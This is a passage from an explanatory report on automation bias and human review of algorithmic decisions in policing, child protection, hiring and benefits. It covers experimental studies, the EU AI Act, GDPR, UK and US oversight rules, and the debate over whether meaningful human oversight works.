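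Those two results should have made the officer less confident. If the app returns two different people for the same woman, at least one result is wrong, however high its similarity score. The court noted that only fingerprints could have settled who she was.

Police face-recognition searches for unknown suspects usually produce a ranked list, from which an investigator picks a candidate. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 for a shop theft he had not committed. According to the ACLU, which represented him, an old driving-licence photograph of him was only the ninth-best match. The report sent to detectives carried a warning that it was only an investigative lead and not probable cause for an arrest. Detectives then put Williams's picture in a photo line-up, and a security contractor who had seen only the shop's video picked him out.

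The detectives had followed the warning in that they looked for more evidence, but the line-up depended on the search. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, and the contractor then compared his photograph with a memory of the same video. An innocent lookalike would tend to be picked both times. Counting the line-up as separate confirmation is signal dependence neglect, and a more precise match score would not have prevented it. Evidence of where Williams was at the time of the theft would have been much more useful, because it doesn't depend on his face.

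The rank could still have served as a weight. Detectives who see that eight other people matched the picture better have a strong reason to doubt the match, but they can't see this if they receive only one name and a photograph. A written warning on every search can't replace the rank, because it is the same for a first-place match and a ninth-place one.

### Which cases become public

The Federation of American Scientists has counted at least nine wrongful arrests after face searches. Working out how often such searches go wrong would also require knowing how many leads police acted on, since nine wrongful arrests would be far more alarming out of 100 leads than out of 100,000. The count is also probably too low, because it includes only people whose innocence came to light and whose cases attracted attention. It may miss innocent people who pleaded guilty to avoid a longer sentence.

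Public cases also make over-reliance easier to see than under-reliance. When police arrest the wrong person because of a search result, a lawyer can trace the mistake to the software, but when a detective dismisses a correct match, the crime just remains unsolved. If a child comes to harm after a team explains away a high score, there may be a scandal, but nobody outside the agency may learn that there was a score. The Douglas County transcripts, which cover ordinary meetings as well as failures, mostly show this kind of under-reliance.

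Agencies also choose what they publish. A conference speech is likely to feature a success rate, and a vendor has little reason to report its errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that technical faults like Allegheny County's are not uncommon, but organisations rarely disclose them. Researchers could study that fault only because the county was open about it, and such a county may also be better than most at training its staff to catch errors.

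Courts can force the release of some records, but usually only those about decisions that led to action. Kasubhai's order required ICE to report every 30 days on warrantless arrests in Oregon and to document the circumstances of each. If an officer sees a confidence score of 77, checks the address, finds that the person has moved and drives away, the reports will not include that visit.

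## Review procedures and legal duties meant to improve reliance

One procedure that researchers propose against over-reliance is to have people form a provisional view before they see the system's output. Douglas County's screening teams already did this with each family's score, and a high score then changed only two decisions. Many procedures of this kind share a weakness, which is that they can fairly easily make people follow a system less, but it is much harder to limit that effect to cases where the system is wrong.

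### Deciding first, asking or waiting

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested what they call cognitive forcing, which puts a small obstacle between people and the AI's advice so that they think before accepting it. Their 199 paid online participants looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace in order to cut carbohydrates. Some had to choose before the AI's suggestion appeared, some had to click to see it, and some had to wait for it. Taken together, these obstacles led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions than when the suggestion and its explanation appeared immediately.

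People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't. An agency that requires such a procedure might therefore find that staff dislike it and that it mainly improves the work of those who would have checked the advice anyway.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the decide-first version on 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The extra step did not make them slower.

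Whether a general drop in agreement improves decisions depends on how often the system is right. Suppose an official and a system disagree about 100 yes-or-no cases, and the system is right in 60. If a new procedure makes the official reject an extra tenth of both the right and the wrong advice, the official loses six correct decisions and gains four. Such a procedure improves accuracy only if the system is wrong in more than half of the disagreements. Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of the rearrest experiment suggests that predicting first changed how often people followed the AI without helping them choose the right cases.

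Requiring people to ask for advice may barely reduce how often they consult it when asking is easy. In the film-question experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, participants who could consult the AI on request did so for most questions. Overconfident officials may have the opposite problem and never ask.

Recording a first answer is also useful even if it changes no one's decision. The agency can see how often staff switch, in which direction and at which scores, which it can't learn from override rates. It also has a record of each person's opinion before the score could influence it. But staff would have to answer honestly, and someone who expects to see the score in a minute may just enter a placeholder.

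### Training on the system's mistakes

Letting people see a system fail is more effective than telling them it can fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested this in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, where 24 participants ran a simulated process-control system using an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced the aid's failures in training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had not, but they still didn't check everything they needed to.

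Warning people that an AI system can make errors may also help. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, asked people to shortlist job applicants using a dashboard with AI recommendations. Some participants received general information about the system, some learned that it could make errors, and some received a reminder that they were responsible for the decision. The warning led to more checking, but the reminder did not. People who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants.

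This last result is a correlation, and careful people may both check more and choose better. Kupfer and colleagues report that the warning led people to check more and rate their own decisions higher, which is weaker evidence than an improvement in the decisions themselves. Their other recommendation, to show data in less aggregated form, also has limited support. People whose dashboard condensed the data more spent less time on its summary level, but that doesn't necessarily mean they reviewed it less well.

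In Skitka's study, students who were taught about the two kinds of automation error followed fewer wrong instructions than other students but missed about as many unannounced events. None of these studies tested public officials. An agency that wants to try the method could build exercises from its own closed cases, including some where the tool was badly wrong.

The agency would need to choose the training cases deliberately. If a tool is wrong in 5% of cases, a trainee who works through 20 random ones has a 36% chance of seeing no errors. An exercise in which half of the recommendations are wrong gives more practice at spotting errors, but could teach staff to distrust a tool that is usually right. The trainer should therefore tell staff the real error rate and let them practise on a realistic mixture afterwards. This takes staff time, and the agency would have to repeat it when the system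 changes.

### Reasons for accepting and for overriding

Agencies often make overriding a system harder than following it. In Allegheny County, a screener needed a supervisor's approval to turn away a family with the "mandatory" label but not to investigate one. If only an override requires a written explanation, a busy official has an incentive to accept doubtful advice. Requiring an explanation in both cases would remove that incentive.

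Kentucky's 2011 bail reform imposed a one-sided requirement on judges, who had to give a reason only when they departed from the default of release without a money bond. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson (2018) found that judges changed their bail decisions considerably at first but gradually returned to their old habits. The reform changed several things at once, so this finding doesn't isolate the effect of requiring reasons, but it suggests that such a requirement won't reduce overrides for long.

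The evidence for asking for reasons in both directions is indirect. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. This seems to conflict with the hiring experiment, where a reminder of responsibility had no such effect. The difference may be that people work harder when they expect to justify their decisions to someone than when they merely read that they are responsible.

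Writing down a reason doesn't guarantee a better decision. The Douglas County teams readily found reasons to dismiss high scores, some of them based on mistaken ideas about the tool. It might be more useful to have officials list relevant information that the system lacks. Officials who can list only facts from the family's old file would then have reason to suspect that they are counting the same evidence twice. Even a two-minute form would take 333 hours of staff time at an agency that handles 10,000 cases a year.

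### Withholding weak recommendations

A system can also withhold its output when its confidence is low. The Allegheny policy partly does this, since the tool makes no recommendation for most families in the middle of the scale. Agarwal and colleagues found that uncertain predictions made radiologists' decisions worse, which supports this approach, but in the related fact-checking experiment, withholding the probability made no significant difference.

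*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2022) tested separately the effects of telling people that an AI system had deferred to them and of showing them its prediction. Participants looked for animals in wildlife camera pictures, and the system gave them the pictures on which its confidence was low. They did better when they were told that the system had deferred but did not see its prediction. An agency could copy this by displaying "the system can't tell, please decide" and hiding the underlying number.

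The right cut-off for withholding recommendations depends on how often caseworkers would be right without them. Suppose an agency withholds every recommendation that is less than 65% likely to be right, and this covers 500 cases in which the system would be right 60% of the time. Following the system would give 300 correct decisions. If caseworkers are right 70% of the time in those cases, withholding gives 350. If the cases are hard for everyone and caseworkers are right only 55% of the time, withholding gives 275, which is 25 fewer than following the system.

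Withholding the number also removes evidence that might settle a close case. In child protection or bail, an agency would have to explain to a family or defendant why it calculated the number and kept it from the decision-maker.

### European law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires a company that supplies a high-risk AI system to enable the people who oversee it to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and override it. The company must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias, a possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as it stood in July 2026. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

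These rules do not require a confidence score, let alone a calibrated one, although a score could help staff interpret the output. They mention over-reliance but not under-reliance, which was the more common pattern in the Douglas County meetings. A duty to make staff aware of over-reliance is a weak remedy unless the supplier makes it specific, since the word "Verify" made no significant difference to Skitka's students.

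The Act has a stronger rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each checker catches 60% of false matches and they err independently, together they catch 84%, but the second check adds nothing when the same resemblance fools both. EU or national law can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control or asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

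None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), citing delays in technical standards and national supervision among its reasons. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the regulation, including the new dates.

| What the rules cover | Date |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, including many in policing, migration and public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
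| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A public authority that starts using a listed system before December 2027 can therefore wait until August 2030 to comply, unless the system's design changes significantly. Standards bodies had published only one of the expected standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025, updated October 2026).

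A duty to train staff already applies, but the July regulation weakened it. The original duty required organisations to ensure that staff knew enough about AI. Organisations must now "take measures to support" that knowledge, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

Older data-protection law has more immediate force. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. An agency can usually avoid the rule by having a person make the final decision, which raises the question of how much that person must do.

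The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that people will repay. SCHUFA would not reveal how it weighted the inputs and argued that lenders made the actual decisions. If the court had accepted that argument, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the lender could not have explained it.

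On this reading, whether a score is lawful can depend on how people use it. The case concerned a company that sells scores to others, so it is less certain how the ruling applies to a tool that an agency runs for its own staff. But an agency that wants to show that its officials do not draw strongly on a score would need evidence of how much they rely on it. A log showing that a person clicked "approve" each time would be poor evidence, and so would a high agreement rate, because officials may agree with a score for their own reasons.

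Regulators have an easier task when nobody reviewed the decision at all. In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists Article 22 among the legal grounds. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), the investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. Uber said it would appeal. The case does not settle how thorough a human review has to be.

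### British law

In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox explains that new rules replaced Article 22 in the UK on 5 February 2026. The new rules allow automated decisions with safeguards, whereas Article 22 generally banned them, with exceptions. Some restrictions remain, notably for sensitive data.

The *Data Protection Act 2018*, as amended, contains a separate version of these rules for police and other law-enforcement bodies. It defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. People must be able to learn about a significant automated decision, comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. The police can suspend these safeguards for reasons such as protecting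 an investigation, but must then reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable.

The British data-protection regulator, the ICO, has tried to define meaningful involvement for organisations in general. Under its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should understand the system, consider the relevant data, and have the authority to change the outcome before it takes effect. This must happen for every decision, not just in spot checks, and the organisation should record the reviewer's involvement. In November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. A draft ICO impact assessment (2026) cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful involvement inconsistently.

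The draft criteria describe what a reviewer must be able to do, but an agency could meet them all with reviewers who make the system's decisions worse. A radiologist who reads the same image as the AI has training, authority and access to the data, and may still count the same evidence twice. The criteria do not require the reviewer to have information that the system lacks, although this may matter more than a second look at the same file. The right to comment on a decision could help, because the person affected often knows things that no database contains.

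### The American "principal basis" test

A 2025 memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget classifies an AI system as high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. US federal agencies must test such a system before use, assess and monitor its effects, train staff and give affected people a way to appeal, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements. Some uses, such as biometric identification, are presumed to be high-impact, but an agency can decide that a particular tool is not.

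The Department of Homeland Security has done so for several tools. In the opinion article *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026), an analyst at the legal group Democracy Forward, objects to the department's reasoning that a person reviews the output before anyone acts. She argues that people can't unsee a recommendation, so their later judgment is never independent of it. One of her examples is ELITE, the immigration agency's address tool.

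Her general claim is too strong, because a recommendation can affect a decision without being a principal basis for it. In Allegheny County, screeners who saw wrongly low scores still investigated many families whose files were worrying.

Her example of automated surveillance towers on the border is stronger. The towers scan the landscape and alert agents when they detect what seems to be a person. The department says the AI merely reports that something is present. Froude replies that agents can't watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go. An agent who arrives can discover that an alert was false, but human review can't catch the people or places the system failed to flag, because agents review only the alerts.

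The same problem arises in hiring. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (FedScoop, 2026) describes a memo on AI in recruitment that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal employment, sent to agencies on 27 August 2026. The White House policy presumes that AI use in federal employment decisions is high-impact. OPM nevertheless concluded that tools for evaluating applicants generally are not high-impact if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. OPM reasons that the official's own review then justifies the decision. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, wrote that "overly cautious" agencies had been treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact.

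Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, called the guidance a generally positive step because it gives agencies clear instructions. He objected to how it treats applicant evaluations, because a tool that summarises and recommends candidates can strongly affect who gets the job without being covered by the safeguards. He and OPM agree that labelling a tool high-impact does not ban it.

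OPM's condition would be hard to meet if agencies applied it literally. Suppose a tool ranks 500 applicants and an official reads only the files of the top 20. The official has reviewed 20 recommendations to proceed and none of the 480 recommendations to reject. Even for the 20, a signature doesn't show that the review was independent. In the European experiment, hiring and banking professionals followed a biased system as often as a fair one. An agency could find out whether its reviewers meet the condition by testing and monitoring the tool, but the exemption removes the duty to do so.

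### Green's critique and the replies

Ben Green made a broader case against such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and found three approaches. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that officials keep the discretion to override the algorithm, and some require that human involvement be meaningful. The European, British and American rules all use at least one of these approaches.

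Green argues that all three assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, but the evidence suggests they cannot. A ban on solely automated decisions is easy to satisfy with a superficial check. Officials with discretion often choose the wrong recommendations to override, and training or explanations have not reliably fixed this. The rules also do harm by making a flawed system look safe enough to adopt and by letting the agency and its supplier blame the official when something goes wrong.

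He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, before the public can review and approve the plan. Others share his diagnosis. The economics researcher Johannes Walter warns in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

The best evidence that people can contribute something beyond a tool's recommendations comes from officials at work. In the Colorado trial, children fared better when screening teams had a score, although the teams also knew about the new allegation and did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. In Dane County, the judge did better than the bail tool's recommendations.

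Green's critique still holds in a narrower form. These officials added information or made good decisions of their own, which is different from detecting a system's errors on request. The Colorado estimate is also imprecise, the Dane County evidence comes from one judge, and most of the judges that Angelova and her co-authors studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. So the claim that people are unable to oversee algorithms is too general, but a legislature can't assume that another agency's reviewers will perform as well as the Colorado teams.

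The two sides disagree less about what an agency should do. The Colorado trial produced the kind of evidence that Green asks for. His objection is strongest against policies like OPM's, under which an agency may not have to collect such evidence if it has a reviewer.

Human review may also be worth having for reasons other than accuracy. A person who loses a benefit or a job may reasonably want someone to hear their side and answer for the decision. This supports a right to be heard, but it isn't a reason to believe the reviewer will catch the system's mistakes.

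### Staff and time

All of these procedures need people. At an event in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because cuts had left the department without enough staff and contract support. He wanted AI agents to do the work and then report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, spoke in favour of human involvement at the same event.

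Rojas was talking about IT tools and networks, so the remark doesn't show that his department has stopped reviewing decisions about people. But the arithmetic is similar for such decisions. If an agency decides 50,000 benefit claims a year and gives each a ten-minute review, it needs about 8,300 hours, or roughly five full-time employees. If it loses half of those employees, it can review every claim for five minutes or half of the claims for ten.

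A good confidence score could help it choose. Suppose the system makes 2,500 errors, 80% of them in the less confident half of the claims. Reviewers catch half of the errors they see in ten minutes and a quarter in five. A quick look at everything would then catch 625 errors, while a proper review of the less confident half would catch 1,000. The full staff would have caught 1,250. (This ignores correct decisions that reviewers might spoil.)

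Some experimental evidence supports allocating review time according to the AI's confidence. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that people given more time were less likely to stick to an AI's suggestion. Allocating time by the AI's confidence, together with an explanation, improved results when the AI was unsure and wrong. The experiments did not involve public officials, who also face deadlines and interruptions.

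The more efficient plan leaves 25,000 claims without a human decision. In the EU, that could breach Article 22 unless an exception applies. In Britain, the agency could treat those claims as automated decisions and provide the safeguards, but it could not describe them as reviewed just because it occasionally spot-checked some. A five-minute look at every claim would be easier to defend as human involvement, even though it would catch fewer errors.

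Under the efficient plan, reviewers would also never see the 500 errors that the system made with high confidence. The agency could have reviewers check a random sample of the high-confidence claims. Checking 1,000 claims at ten minutes each would take about 167 hours. If reviewers caught half of the errors, as before, they would find around ten. If they found 20 or 30 the next year, the agency would have reason to suspect that the score had stopped working.
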